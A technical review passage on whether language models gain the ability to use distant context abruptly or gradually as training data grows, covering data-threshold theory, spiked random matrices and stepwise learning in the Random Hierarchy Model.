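# Whether language models acquire longer-context prediction abruptly or gradually as training data increases

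## What does it mean for a language model to use longer context?

A language model predicts the next word of a text from the words before it. Sometimes the most useful word is far back, as in "The cellist missed the morning train, sat in the station café until dusk with an old newspaper and a cold cup of tea, and never once let go of her cello." The words just before the end, "let go of her", could as easily be followed by a bag, a coat or a ticket as by an instrument. Only "cellist", nearly thirty words earlier, points to "cello". A model trained on little text predicts mostly from the last few words and would probably miss it, while training on much more text lets a model also improve its predictions using words further back. The question is whether that improvement appears abruptly at some threshold amount of training text or grows gradually.

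Paperno, Kruszewski and colleagues (2016), in *The LAMBADA dataset*, collected 10,022 passages of this sort from novels. They kept a passage only if two people in a row guessed its last word from the whole passage and nobody, in up to ten attempts by different people, guessed it from the last sentence alone. About one candidate in 25 met both conditions. Most of the others failed because the first reader could not guess the word even from the whole passage, so a longer context removes only part of the uncertainty about what comes next. No language model they tested got even 1 per cent of the words right, though they had made the test harder for models by discarding passages that were easy for simpler models.

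### Tokens, loss and entropy

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) gives an average of four to five characters per token. The lag of an earlier token is its distance, in tokens, from the one the model is predicting, so the immediately preceding token has lag 1.

At each position in a text, the model gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Its loss at that position is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. With base-2 logarithms, the loss is measured in bits. If the next token is "cello", a model that gave it a probability of 1/2 has a loss of 1 bit, and one that gave it 1/64 has a loss of 6 bits. The average loss over a large body of text is the cross-entropy loss, and training adjusts the model's parameters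 to lower it. This is also the average number of bits per token needed to store the text using a code based on the model's predictions.

We can see what context contributes only by splitting this average by how much context the model had. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) defines the n-gram loss L_n as the average cross-entropy when a given model predicts the next token from exactly n preceding tokens. The conditional entropy H_n is a property of the text, the lowest average cross-entropy that any predictor could reach with those n tokens. The gap L_n − H_n is never negative and measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones.

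H_n cannot rise as n grows, because a predictor can always ignore an extra token. It approaches the entropy rate, H_inf, as the context gets longer, but the value of H_inf for English is unknown. Claude Shannon, who estimated the entropy of English by having people guess the next letter, thought his results leveled off at around 100 characters. Scheibner and colleagues ran four language models over web text and found that the loss was still falling at about 10,000 characters, although it seemed to level off for poetry. Their results are consistent with an entropy rate of zero but do not establish it.

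The differential loss, L_n minus L_(n-1), is the change in loss from extending the context to include the n-th token back, and it is normally negative. It measures how much that token improves prediction when the nearer tokens are already in the context. This can be much less than the token would help on its own. For example, if "cellist" appears again near the end of the context, the first mention adds little.

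In this example with invented numbers, a predictor with no context has a loss of 8.0 bits. We compare a model trained on little text with one trained on more.

| n | H_n | L_n, little text | Differential loss, little text | L_n, more text | Differential loss, more text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 6.1 | −1.9 | 6.0 | −2.0 |
| 2 | 5.0 | 5.5 | −0.6 | 5.1 | −0.9 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 5.4 | −0.1 | 4.7 | −0.4 |
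| 4 | 4.2 | 5.4 | 0.0 | 4.6 | −0.1 |

Knowing the fourth token back can reduce uncertainty about the next token by 0.3 bits, from 4.5 to 4.2. The model trained on little text achieves none of this reduction, while the better-trained model achieves 0.1 bits of it.

Training works on windows of T tokens of context, cut from the text at arbitrary points. At the first prediction in a window the model has one token to go on, at the next it has two, and so on up to T. The training loss is therefore the plain mean of the n-gram losses:

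L = (L_1 + L_2 + … + L_T) / T

With T = 4, the training loss is 5.6 bits for the first model and 5.1 bits for the second. Distant tokens have little effect on this mean because only the later positions in a window come after them. If the full benefit of the fourth token appeared all at once, L_4 would fall by 0.3 bits and the training loss by 0.075 bits.

L_n also depends on what else the model had to learn. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) found that modestly sized models trained on 8-token windows predicted tokens at the very first positions better than its largest models trained on 1,024-token windows. A high L_2 can therefore mean that a model used its capacity for other predictions, so L_n is a reliable estimate of H_n only when the model is large, well trained and no longer improving at that n.

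### Three horizontal axes

"As training increases" can refer to three different experiments.

Dataset size, P, is the amount of distinct training text. To plot loss against P, experimenters train a separate model for each value, as Cagnetta and colleagues did. A training step is one update of the model's parameters. To plot loss against steps, experimenters use checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during a single run. Model size is the number of parameters. To plot loss against model size, they train a separate model of each size on the same training text.

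In single-pass training, each step uses a new batch of tokens, so doubling the number of steps also doubles the amount of distinct text. A checkpoint halfway through a run has therefore been trained on half the data, but it may differ from a model whose entire training run used only that half.

A mid-run checkpoint can't stand in for a finished shorter run, partly because of the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. Most runs lower it towards the end on a schedule fixed in advance. *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations* (2024) shows that this final cooldown brings a sharp fall in loss, which a mid-run checkpoint has not yet had. *Survey of Optimizers* (2026) notes that under the common cosine schedule, a checkpoint at the midpoint differs from a finished run of half the length because its learning rate was set for the longer run.

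A model's progress can be limited by the number of training steps or by the amount of training data. Kaplan and colleagues trained models of 300 million parameters on subsets of different sizes and compared them with a run on unrestricted text. The test loss typically followed the unrestricted run for a while and then diverged from it. Before that point, the loss depended on the number of steps, and the size of the dataset made almost no difference. A sudden improvement during that period would therefore be a result of optimisation and would not show how much text a model needs to learn to use longer context.

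When text repeats, two runs with the same number of training steps can have had very different amounts of data to learn from. Kaplan and colleagues' default run took 250,000 steps of about 524,000 tokens each, or some 131 billion tokens, from a training set of roughly 22 billion, so it made nearly six passes over the data. Chai and Xiong (2026) measured the value of extra passes in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* On a second pass, a token is worth 0.87 to 1.02 times as much as a fresh one. The average value of repeated tokens falls to half after four or five passes when training is short relative to model size, and after about ten when it is long. In models trained on only five tokens per parameter, eight passes brought the value down to zero or below. *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025) reports a related result for linear regression, where the number of passes that count almost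 as fresh data depends on the size and distribution of the dataset.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) separate the effects of training steps, data and model size most cleanly, in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*. They followed one model of 1.5 billion parameters through 300 billion tokens to study training steps. To study data, they trained a fixed model in 50 separate runs on budgets from 1 to 35 billion tokens, each with a complete learning-rate schedule. To study model size, they trained 60 models on 10 billion tokens each.

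Along all three axes, the average loss falls roughly as a power law. A quantity y follows a power law in x if y = A·x^(−α) for constants A and α, sometimes after subtracting a floor that y never goes below. Every doubling of x then multiplies y by the same factor, and the curve is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. In Kaplan and colleagues' fits, doubling the number of parameters multiplies the loss by 0.95, and their exponent of 0.095 for data implies a factor of about 0.94 per doubling of the dataset. Because every doubling has the same proportional effect, no particular amount of text stands out on such a curve as the point where something happened.

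### What "abrupt" can mean, and of what

People who call a change abrupt may have any of three claims in mind.

In the simplest sense, a rise is abrupt if it is narrow on a stated axis. Suppose the benefit from lag 20 goes from 10 to 90 per cent of its full value as the dataset grows from 10 to 20 million tokens. That rise looks steep on a logarithmic plot from 1 million to 100 billion tokens, but gradual on one from 5 to 40 million. The width is therefore only meaningful as a number, and for dataset size the natural choice is a ratio, which here is a factor of two.

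Calling a change a phase transition is a stronger claim. The term comes from physics and means that the rise narrows as the system grows, becoming a true jump or kink in the limit of infinite size. Under the definition in *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), every finite curve is smooth and only the limiting curve changes sharply, so a single curve cannot establish a phase transition, however steep it is. The evidence has to come from curves for systems of different sizes, and formal tests check whether the rise narrows as size increases. A change that stays smooth however large the system becomes is a crossover. Zhao also requires a claim to name both what grows and what is measured. For context use, what grows could be the model, the vocabulary or the lag, and the answer may depend on which.

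The weakest claim is that the rise occurs around a definite amount of training data, however gradual it is. A theory might correctly predict that lag 20 becomes useful at around 15 million tokens even if the benefit grows gradually over a hundredfold increase in data. Writers often use "threshold" in this sense, but readers can easily take it to mean one of the two stronger claims.

Which loss is measured matters just as much. It could be the loss on one token instance, such as the "cello" that ends the sentence above, the differential loss at one lag, which averages over every token in the test text, or the average loss, which pools all the lags as well. A loss that changes smoothly at one of these levels may still change abruptly at the level below. If the loss on each of a thousand token instances drops by 3 bits in a single jump, and the jumps are spread evenly (on a logarithmic scale)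 between a million and a billion tokens of training data, the average over them declines steadily across the whole range, and no single jump moves it by more than 0.003 bits. It is safer to infer abrupt changes on individual tokens from an abrupt change in the average, because a large sudden drop in the average requires many tokens to improve together.

### Two shapes for the same curve

For a single lag, the dispute comes down to the shape of one function. Cagnetta and colleagues write the differential loss at dataset size P as

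L_n − L_(n-1) = (H_n − H_(n-1)) × f(P / P*_n)

The first factor on the right is the full benefit available from the n-th token back. The onset function f is the fraction of that benefit the model has realised. P*_n is the data threshold, the dataset size at which correlations between tokens n apart rise above sampling noise. In the invented example, f at lags 1 to 4 is 0.95, 0.6, 0.2 and 0 for the model trained on little text, and 1.0, 0.9, 0.8 and about 0.33 for the one trained on more.

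In the abrupt picture, f jumps from zero to one at the threshold. At any dataset size, the model therefore makes full use of every lag up to a sharp prediction horizon and no use of longer lags. In the gradual picture, f is close to zero well below the threshold and rises through it, and the remaining shortfall, 1 − f, shrinks as a power law. At x times the threshold, the shortfall is proportional to x^(−δ), where the exponent δ determines how quickly it shrinks.

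A simple curve with these properties is f(x) = x^δ / (1 + x^δ). With δ = 1, the model has 10 per cent of the benefit at a ninth of the threshold and 90 per cent at nine times the threshold, so the rise between those points takes an 81-fold increase in data. With δ = 4, the same rise takes a threefold increase. As δ grows without limit, the curve approaches the step. The abrupt and gradual pictures are therefore two ends of one family of curves. Cagnetta and colleagues' assumption covers the whole family, because they let δ differ from lag to lag and take any value from zero to infinity. Their formula specifies where the rise occurs for each lag, but its width has to be measured by experiment.

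If f has the same shape at every lag, the rise at lag 100 spans the same ratio of dataset sizes as the rise at lag 2, but occurs at larger sizes. Each rise would then have a definite location but would not narrow as the lag grows, so there would be no phase transition in the lag. The shape of f also determines how more text lowers the loss. If f is a step, more text helps only by bringing longer lags into use, whereas if f rises gradually, some of the gain comes from lags the model already uses. With δ = 1, about 9 per cent of a lag's benefit is still to come when the dataset is ten times that lag's threshold.

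## Why would more training data let a model use tokens further back?

A distant token usually carries less information about the next token than a near one does, and in a small sample of text a weak relationship looks the same as a coincidence. In a short corpus, "cello" and "ticket" might each appear twice, thirty words after "cellist". A model needs much more text to distinguish the real relationship from the coincidence. In *Towards a theory of how the structure of language is acquired*, Cagnetta and Wyart (2024) used this observation to conjecture that, if correlations between tokens weaken with distance, a model trained on P examples can extract information only from a window whose length depends on P. Cagnetta and colleagues later extended the argument to predict how the loss on ordinary text falls, using only how fast the text's correlations fade and how fast its conditional entropy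 declines.

### Signal and sampling noise

The argument starts with pairs of tokens. For a lag n, take any two tokens μ and ν from the vocabulary and compare how often ν comes n places after μ with how often it would do so by chance:

C_μν(n) = Pr(X_i = μ and X_(i+n) = ν) − Pr(X_i = μ) × Pr(X_(i+n) = ν)

Here X_i is the token at position i. The values for all pairs form the covariance matrix C(n), which has one row and one column for each vocabulary token. If tokens n positions apart are independent, every entry is zero.

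Cagnetta and colleagues summarise the strength of this matrix by its largest singular value, ‖C(n)‖. A singular value decomposition splits a matrix into patterns, each linking a weighted set of earlier tokens to a weighted set of later ones. In English, one pattern might link musical words to other musical words. Each singular value is the strength of one pattern, so the largest belongs to the pattern that is easiest to find.

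C(n) is simple to calculate for an invented language with only two tokens, a and b. Each token makes up half the text, and two tokens n apart match with probability (1 + ε)/2. The entries of C(n) are then ε/4 and −ε/4, and its largest singular value is ε/2, which is also how far the probability of a match exceeds one half. If ε is 0.02, tokens n apart match 51 per cent of the time.

Someone who doesn't know ε has to estimate it by counting matches. In a sample of P pairs, the share of matches has a standard error of 1/(2√P). With 100 pairs, that is 5 percentage points, five times an excess of 1 point. The error equals the excess at P = 1/ε², or 2,500 pairs.

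The same reasoning works for a full vocabulary. Estimating each entry of C(n) from P pairs gives an error of order P^(−1/2), and these errors form a noise matrix whose largest singular value also shrinks as P^(−1/2). By a standard result, Weyl's inequality, adding the noise matrix cannot move any singular value by more than that amount. A pattern well above the noise therefore survives in the estimate, while a weaker one can disappear into it. Setting the signal equal to the noise gives the data threshold:

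‖C(n)‖ = c/√P, so P*_n = c²/‖C(n)‖²

Detecting a correlation half as strong takes four times as much data. The constant c depends on the vocabulary, and Cagnetta and colleagues do not derive its value. They also treat the P pairs as independent draws, although neighbouring pairs in running text are not. The formula therefore predicts the ratio between the thresholds for two lags better than it predicts either threshold in tokens.

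### How fast the horizon grows

To go from a single lag to all of them, the theory needs to know how the correlations fade. Cagnetta and colleagues assume a power law, which they check against text: ‖C(n)‖ is proportional to n^(−β). Substituting this into the threshold gives

P*_n ∝ n^(2β)

and solving for n gives the prediction horizon, the furthest lag that P tokens of training text can make useful:

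n*(P) ∝ P^(1/(2β))

The factor of 2 is there because sampling noise falls only as the square root of the amount of data. TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by language models, has a measured β of 0.88, so its threshold grows as n^1.76.

| Horizon multiplied by | Training data multiplied by |
|---|---|
| 2 | 3.4 |
| 4 | 11 |
| 10 | 58 |
| 100 | 3,300 |

Doubling the data lengthens the horizon by about 48 per cent. These factors are sensitive to β. Within one standard error of β (0.06), a tenfold longer horizon requires between 44 and 76 times as much data.

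Because the correlations fall with distance as a power law, each additional token of horizon takes a smaller proportional increase in data than the one before. If the correlations instead halved with each token of distance, each additional token of horizon would require quadrupling the data, and the horizon would stay short.

Pairs of tokens can determine how far back a model uses context, even though it predicts from the whole context at once, because it may not need to learn every long sequence separately. Counting what followed each exact sequence would take too much data, since the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with their length. A vocabulary of 8,192 tokens, the size Cagnetta and colleagues used, allows 67 million sequences of two tokens and 550 billion of three. Cagnetta and Wyart showed for an artificial grammar that a learner can avoid this by grouping sequences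 that have the same correlations with the token to be predicted. These sequences come from the same hidden symbol in the grammar, so the learner can treat them as one. The amount of data it needs then grows as a power of the context length instead of exponentially.

### From the horizon to the loss

The training loss over a window of T tokens is equal to a starting loss plus the contribution of each lag:

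L = H_0 + Σ (T − n + 1)/T × (L_n − L_(n−1)), summed over n from 1 to T

H_0 is the entropy of a token with no context, and a model quickly learns to match it. Cagnetta and colleagues drop all lags beyond the horizon from this sum because their differential losses are close to zero. They also treat the weights (T − n + 1)/T as constants that do not affect the scaling, which is reasonable when the horizon is much shorter than the window.

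Each remaining differential loss consists of the full benefit of that lag, H_n − H_(n−1), and a shortfall. Adding the full benefits to H_0 cancels all the intermediate entropies and leaves only the entropy at the horizon:

L(P) ≈ H_(n*(P)) + Σ E_n(P), summed over n up to n*(P)

E_n(P) = (H_(n−1) − H_n) × (1 − f(P/P*_n))

The excess loss E_n is the part of lag n's benefit that the model has not yet realised. In the previous section's invented table, the model trained on little text has a horizon of 3. The entropy at that horizon is 4.5 bits, and the excess losses for the three lags are 0.1, 0.4 and 0.4 bits, or 0.9 bits in total. The model's loss with three or more tokens of context is therefore 5.4 bits. More data can lower this loss by lengthening the horizon, which reduces the 4.5 bits of entropy, or by improving the use of the nearest three tokens, which reduces the 0.9 bits of excess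 loss.

How quickly the loss falls depends on which of these is slower. Cagnetta and colleagues assume a second power law, H_n − H_inf ∝ n^(−γ), for the approach of the conditional entropy to the entropy rate. At the horizon, n is proportional to P^(1/(2β)), so

H_(n*(P)) − H_inf ∝ P^(−γ/(2β))

For the excess losses, they use the tail of the onset function. Far above the threshold, the unrealised share of a lag's benefit is (P*_n/P)^δ, and the benefit itself shrinks with the lag as n^(−γ−1). Summing the product over all lags up to the horizon gives one of two results. If δ is larger than γ/(2β), most of the excess comes from lags near the horizon, and the total falls as P^(−γ/(2β)), in step with the entropy term. If δ is smaller, most of it comes from short lags that the model started to use long ago and is still slow to master, and the total falls only as P^(−δ). The slower rate wins:

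L(P) − H_inf ∝ P^(−min(δ, γ/(2β)))

On TinyStories, γ is about 0.325 and γ/(2β) is about 0.185. If δ is larger than 0.185, doubling the training text reduces the loss above the entropy rate by 12 per cent.

Cagnetta and colleagues call this condition fast learning within the horizon. They expect n-gram models, kernel methods and shallow networks to fail it, because the number of contexts these models must learn separately grows too quickly with n. The deep networks they trained met the condition at the short lags where δ could be estimated.

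"Fast" is a relative term, and the condition is easy to satisfy. For example, the curve f(x) = x^δ/(1 + x^δ) from the previous section satisfies it with δ = 0.5. Going from 10 to 90 per cent of a lag's benefit then takes about 6,600 times as much data, and at 100 times the lag's threshold the benefit is still 9 per cent short of its full value. Yet this curve leads to the same loss exponent as a step function, so a correct prediction of the exponent is not evidence that each lag switches on abruptly.

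### What happens near the threshold

The derivation cuts the sum off at n*(P), as if longer lags contributed nothing, but this is an approximation for working out exponents. The assumption about f covers only its behavior far below and far above the threshold. The theory does not constrain the shape of f between a tenth of the threshold and ten times the threshold, where an abrupt change would have to happen.

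In the two-token language, estimating ε as e increases a learner's average loss by about (ε − e)²/2, measured with natural logarithms. Ignoring the lag (e = 0) therefore adds ε²/2. Using the raw estimate from P pairs adds 1/(2P) on average, so the learner gets a share 1 − P*/P of the available benefit. When P is below the threshold P*, this share is negative because the learner would predict better if it ignored the lag.

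A more cautious learner shrinks its estimate towards zero when data are scarce. With the best possible amount of shrinkage, the share it realises is x/(1 + x), where x = P/P*. This is the gradual curve with δ = 1 from the previous section, which rises from 10 to 90 per cent as P increases 81-fold. Another learner might ignore the lag until x = 1 and then use the raw estimate. Its share stays at zero up to that threshold, where the curve has a kink, and then follows 1 − 1/x. Both learners have the same P* and δ, so the theory's exponents do not determine whether the change is smooth.

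The kink depends on the learner knowing when it has reached the threshold, which it can only infer from noisy data. Suppose it switches when a statistical test with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate finds an excess of matches. The test succeeds 10 per cent of the time when the dataset is 0.13 times the threshold size and 90 per cent of the time when it is 8.6 times that size, a 65-fold range. Averaging over many datasets therefore removes the kink. The ratio is the same for every small ε, so a weaker correlation at a longer lag moves the rise to larger datasets without narrowing the 65-fold range.

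### When detection does become sharp

Cagnetta and colleagues compare their criterion to a case in random matrix theory where a signal becomes detectable at a sharp threshold. Each data point consists of N variables containing noise of variance 1, plus a signal that adds variance s along one hidden direction, called a spike. The statistician has M data points and checks whether the largest eigenvalue of their covariance matrix stands out from the rest.

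Baik, Ben Arous and Péché (2005), in *Phase transition of the largest eigenvalue for non-null complex sample covariance matrices*, proved that when M and N grow together, the signal's eigenvalue stands out only if s exceeds √(N/M). Their proof is for complex-valued Gaussian data with at least as many samples as variables, and they conjectured the same threshold for real data. Below that threshold, the largest eigenvalue has the same limit as with no signal. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026), a textbook, gives an example with 1,000 samples of 500 variables and s = 1.5, where the threshold is about 0.71. The largest noise eigenvalue is about 2.9, and the signal's is about 3.3 by the formula of Baik and colleagues. A signal of 0.5 would not stand out until the number of samples passed 2,000. In general, the number of samples has to exceed N/s², which has the same inverse-square dependence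 on signal strength as P*_n.

The covariance matrix C(n) relates two different positions in a text, which makes it a cross-covariance matrix. In *Better Together*, Swain, Ridout and Nemenman (2025) found the same kind of threshold for such matrices. They also reviewed how well the leading eigenvector of an ordinary covariance matrix recovers the hidden direction, on a scale from 0 to 1. With as many samples as variables, their formula gives zero up to the threshold, 0.42 when the signal is 5 per cent above it and 0.87 at 50 per cent above. Recovery therefore rises very steeply from zero, but without a jump. In simulations with 100 or 200 samples, results followed the theory apart from random fluctuations, which sometimes made a signal detectable just below the threshold.

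The transition is sharp because the number of variables grows with the number of samples. Baik and colleagues showed that its width is proportional to M^(−1/3). With M = N, the natural unit of width is about 40 per cent of the critical signal at 64 samples and 8 per cent at 8,000. They also considered a fixed number of variables, all with the same variance. The largest eigenvalue then converges to its true value with an error that shrinks as M^(−1/2), and there is no critical point.

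Language-model training resembles the fixed case, because the vocabulary stays fixed while the training text grows. More text improves the estimates of the entries of C(n) without adding rows or columns. The vocabulary does not grow with the lag either, so the signal-to-noise argument gives no reason to expect sharper detection at longer lags.

A fixed matrix can still be large, however. If sampling noise were spread evenly over 8,192 rows and columns, detection might go from unlikely to near certain over quite a narrow range of dataset sizes. In real text the noise is far from even, because a few tokens are very common and an entry's noise grows with the frequency of its two tokens. This makes the matrix behave like a smaller one. The spiked-matrix theorems do not give the width of the range in this case, so it has to be measured in experiments.

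### Detecting a correlation and learning from it

P*_n describes what can be learned from a sample of text, while f describes what a trained network has learned from it. Cagnetta and Wyart acknowledge that they have no proof connecting the two, since a proof would require a theory of how gradient descent behaves in deep networks trained on hierarchical data.

Networks can fail to learn a pattern even when their data contain enough information to identify it. In *Learning from higher-order correlations, efficiently*, Székely, Bardone and colleagues (2023) studied how many samples learners need to distinguish Gaussian noise in d dimensions from noise that is non-Gaussian along one hidden direction. With unlimited computing power, a number proportional to d is enough. Assuming a widely used conjecture, a broad class of efficient algorithms needs about d². Neural networks succeeded with about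 d² samples, but random-feature methods, which keep their internal features fixed and train only the output, did no better than guessing on the same amount of data.

The experiment also shows that a learner can go beyond pairwise correlations. Székely and colleagues rescaled their data so that both classes had the same covariance matrix, so a method that used only pairwise correlations could not tell them apart. Text could contain similar structure. Suppose a and b are equally common, the tokens 10 and 20 places back are independent, and the next token is a when those two tokens are the same and b when they differ. Together the two tokens determine the next one, but neither alone is correlated with it, so C(10) and C(20) are both zero and the formula gives an infinite threshold.

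Models may still usually start using more distant tokens by learning pairwise correlations. *A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models* (2026) proves that, in a simplified model, learning a pairwise signal needs a number of samples nearly proportional to the input dimension d. A higher-order signal needs at least d³ samples when the hidden variables behind the two signals are uncorrelated. If language is similar, pairwise correlations would be a good guide to when most lags start to improve prediction, though not a strict limit.

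Whether any learner can beat a pairwise threshold depends on how much structure the signal has. *The Algorithmic Phase Transition in Correlated Spiked Models* (2025) cites a proof that for spikes without exploitable structure, no statistical test can reliably detect a signal below the spiked-matrix threshold. Even for simple methods, the threshold depends on the matrix used. Swain and colleagues found signals that are detectable in a cross-covariance matrix but not in the two separate covariance matrices. *Spectral Thresholds in Correlated Spiked Models* (2025) identifies the opposite case, where the two variables are only weakly correlated and using one alone works better.

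The clearest example of a network learning from less data than the token-pair threshold comes from Cagnetta, Favero and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages*. They trained transformers, the architecture behind most language models, and convolutional networks on the same artificial grammar. In this grammar, each hidden symbol can be written in m ways, and ℓ is the number of hidden levels the learner has to reconstruct. The loss curves matched transformers needing m^(2ℓ+1) examples and convolutional networks needing m^(ℓ+2), up to a common factor. With m = 4 and ℓ = 3, transformers would need 16 times as many examples.

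Convolutional networks apply the same weights at every position, so a rule they learn near the predicted token, where correlations are strongest, also works further back. Networks with the same local connections but separate weights at each position lost the advantage at deeper levels. Cagnetta and colleagues caution that the result may not carry over to natural language, but they see it as a sign that some other architecture or training method could need less data for long contexts than their theory predicts.

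## When does learning longer context proceed in visible steps?

The clearest steps come from an artificial language, the Random Hierarchy Model. The correlation between the token to be predicted and earlier tokens stays level over a range of lags and then drops, so the correlations at a whole group of lags rise above the sampling noise together as the dataset grows. Transformers trained on this text improve in steps. The language is simple enough that we can calculate where each step should fall, and researchers have since changed its assumptions one at a time to see whether the steps still appear.

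### How the model makes text

The Random Hierarchy Model is a context-free grammar, a set of rules for rewriting hidden symbols until only visible tokens remain. It has L levels of hidden symbols above the tokens, with v possible symbols at each level and v possible tokens. To make a sequence, we pick a symbol at the top level, the root, and use a rule to replace it with s symbols from the level below. We then replace each of those in the same way, and after L rounds there are s^L tokens. Each hidden symbol has m equally likely rules, so it is a little like a meaning that the language can express in m ways.

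Cagnetta and Wyart draw the rules for each language at random once and then keep them fixed. No two symbols may produce the same group of s symbols, so a complete group always identifies its parent. The rules use mv of the v^s possible groups, so the language allows a share q = m/v^(s−1) of them. The tree has the same shape for every sequence, and the network always predicts the last token from all the others. Dataset size is the number of sequences, which this section calls examples.

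The main published case uses v = 32, m = 8, s = 2 and L = 3. Sequences have eight tokens, and the language allows 256 of the 1,024 possible pairs, so q is 1/4. It can produce about 67 million different sequences.

### One threshold for each level

The correlation between an earlier token and the last one depends only on how far up the tree their closest common ancestor is. In an eight-token sequence, the token at lag 1 shares a parent with the last token, those at lags 2 and 3 share a grandparent with it, and those at lags 4 to 7 share only the root. Each level up adds a random choice of rule on each of the two branches, which divides the typical correlation by m. The typical correlation is the same for all lags within a level, so the token at lag 7 is as informative as the one at lag 4.

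As a measure of strength, Cagnetta and Wyart take the root mean square of the entries of the covariance matrix C(n). When v and m are large and the common ancestor is at level ℓ, it is

√((1 − q) / (v³ m^(2ℓ−1)))

The sampling noise on an entry is 1/(v√P). Setting the two equal, as in the general signal-to-noise argument, gives a threshold for each level:

P_ℓ = v m^(2ℓ−1) / (1 − m/v^(s−1))

The numerator counts the possible combinations of v common ancestors, m rules for expanding one, and m² pairs of rules on the two branches at each lower level. The denominator is zero when the language allows every possible group, because the tokens are then independent and no amount of data reveals a correlation.

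| Level of common ancestor | Lags | Threshold (examples) | Possible last tokens remaining | Loss after the step (bits, at most) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No context used | – | – | 32 | 5.0 |
| 1 | 1 | 340 | 8.7 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 2–3 | 22,000 | 3.1 | 1.6 |
| 3 (the root) | 4–7 | 1.4 million | 1.7 | 0.8 |

Each threshold is m² = 64 times the previous one. The fourth column gives the average number of tokens that could still end the sequence, and the base-2 logarithm of that average is an upper bound on the loss. When only the neighbour at lag 1 is known, the average is 8.7, because the true last token is always possible and each of the other 31 tokens has about a one-in-four chance of completing an allowed pair.

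Memorising sequences would help a model little, because 1.4 million examples are only about 2 per cent of those the language can produce. The model has to group pairs of tokens by their hidden parent, as described in the previous section. Measuring whole pairs instead of single tokens weakens the signal and the noise by the same factor, √m, so the thresholds do not change. Once the model has grouped the pairs, it can use the hidden symbols, which correlate with the last token more strongly than their tokens do. Enough data to identify the lowest hidden symbols in a stretch of text is therefore enough to identify the higher ones too, so there is only one threshold per level.

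### What trained networks did

Cagnetta and Wyart trained a separate three-layer transformer for each dataset size and averaged the results over eight languages. The test loss fell in steps that agreed well qualitatively with the calculated thresholds and loss levels. They also found steps with m = 11, where the thresholds are a factor of 121 apart.

Models trained with only one preceding token as context showed the first drop and then levelled off, however much data they had. Models with three preceding tokens showed two drops. The later drops in the full model must therefore come from more distant tokens, because better use of the nearest ones would have produced the same drops in the truncated models.

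The visible plateaus mean that each step is narrower than the rise in the first section's gradual curve with δ = 1. On that curve, going from 10 to 90 per cent of a lag's benefit takes an 81-fold increase in data, so steps 64-fold apart would overlap. Halfway between the first two thresholds (on a logarithmic axis), the loss would still be falling at about three quarters of its speed at the thresholds. Cagnetta and Wyart give no figure for the width of the steps.

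They did test whether the shape of a step depends on m. They trained convolutional networks on languages with different m and divided each dataset size by the calculated threshold. The loss curves for the first step then coincided, and so did those for the second. Dividing by a threshold shifts a curve along a logarithmic axis without stretching it, so curves that coincide span the same ratio of dataset sizes. The steps therefore did not narrow as m grew, at least over the values tried, whereas a phase transition in m would require them to. The gap between steps does grow with m, and longer plateaus make the loss curve look sharper even when no step has become steeper.

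The steps coincide with changes inside the networks. Cagnetta and Wyart examined four-layer convolutional networks trained on a language with v = 16, m = 4 and L = 4, whose first three thresholds are about 85, 1,400 and 22,000 examples. They either swapped a hidden symbol for another, which changes both the tokens below it and what they stand for, or kept the symbol and redrew the rule that expands it, which changes only the tokens. In networks trained on little data, the internal activations responded about equally to both changes. Around the threshold for a given level, the ratio of the second response to the first fell from about 1 to about 0 in the deeper layers, because the network had begun to represent the hidden symbol itself.

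The convolutional networks also departed from the formula. Their first step needed data in proportion to the length of the context window, although the useful token was always the nearest one. Cagnetta and Wyart say this is expected in theory when a network has to find a few relevant inputs among many.

### Many steps make a power law

Each step multiplies the required data by m². Once few candidates remain for the last token, it also multiplies the excess loss (the loss above its final floor) by about q. A line through the steps is therefore a power law in P, with exponent

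log(1/q) / (2 log m)

For v = 32 and m = 8 this is 1/3, so 64 times as much data cuts the excess loss to a quarter. The early steps are less regular. With the floor at 0.36 bits, the excess in the table falls from 4.6 to 2.8, 1.3 and 0.4 bits. Each step leaves 60, 46 and 33 per cent of the previous excess respectively, approaching 25 per cent, so the curve is bent at first and then straightens.

The experiments show three or four steps, and observing many more would take too much data. A ten-level tree would produce sequences of 1,024 tokens, still short for a language model, and reaching its last threshold would take about 6 × 10^18 examples. In their comparison of architectures, Cagnetta and colleagues trained four-layer transformers on several four-level languages, and the excess loss followed the predicted slope in each. The average loss can therefore follow a power law even when the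 model learns in distinct steps.

The same comparison shows that the spacing of the steps depends on the network's architecture as well as the language. Convolutional networks need less data to reach the deeper levels, and each threshold after the second is m times the previous one instead of m² times. In the language with v = 32 and m = 8, the third threshold would be near 175,000 examples instead of 1.4 million.

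The steps are closer together for convolutional networks than for transformers, which makes the power law steeper and doubles the exponent. For v = 16 and m = 4, the exponent is 1/2 for transformers, so doubling the data cuts the excess loss by 29 per cent. The exponent is 1 for convolutional networks, so the same increase in data halves the excess loss. The measured curves agreed with both predictions. Changing the transformer's training algorithm shifted its curve by a constant factor but did not change the slope. However, the convolutional networks had a built-in advantage because each layer combined exactly s neighbouring inputs without overlap, which matches the tree that produced the text.

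*Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* (2026) proves part of the theory by showing that a deep convolutional network trained one layer at a time can learn the random hierarchy model's hierarchy from sequences labelled with their root. Language models are not trained on these labels, so the staircase in token prediction is still supported only by the detection argument and the experiments.

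### Rules of unequal frequency

In the original model every rule is equally common, so all the rules at a level become learnable at the same dataset size. In real language, some words and constructions are far more common than others. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart, 2025) gives the rules at one level a Zipf distribution, in which the k-th most common rule has a frequency proportional to k^−(1+a). A larger a makes the frequencies more unequal.

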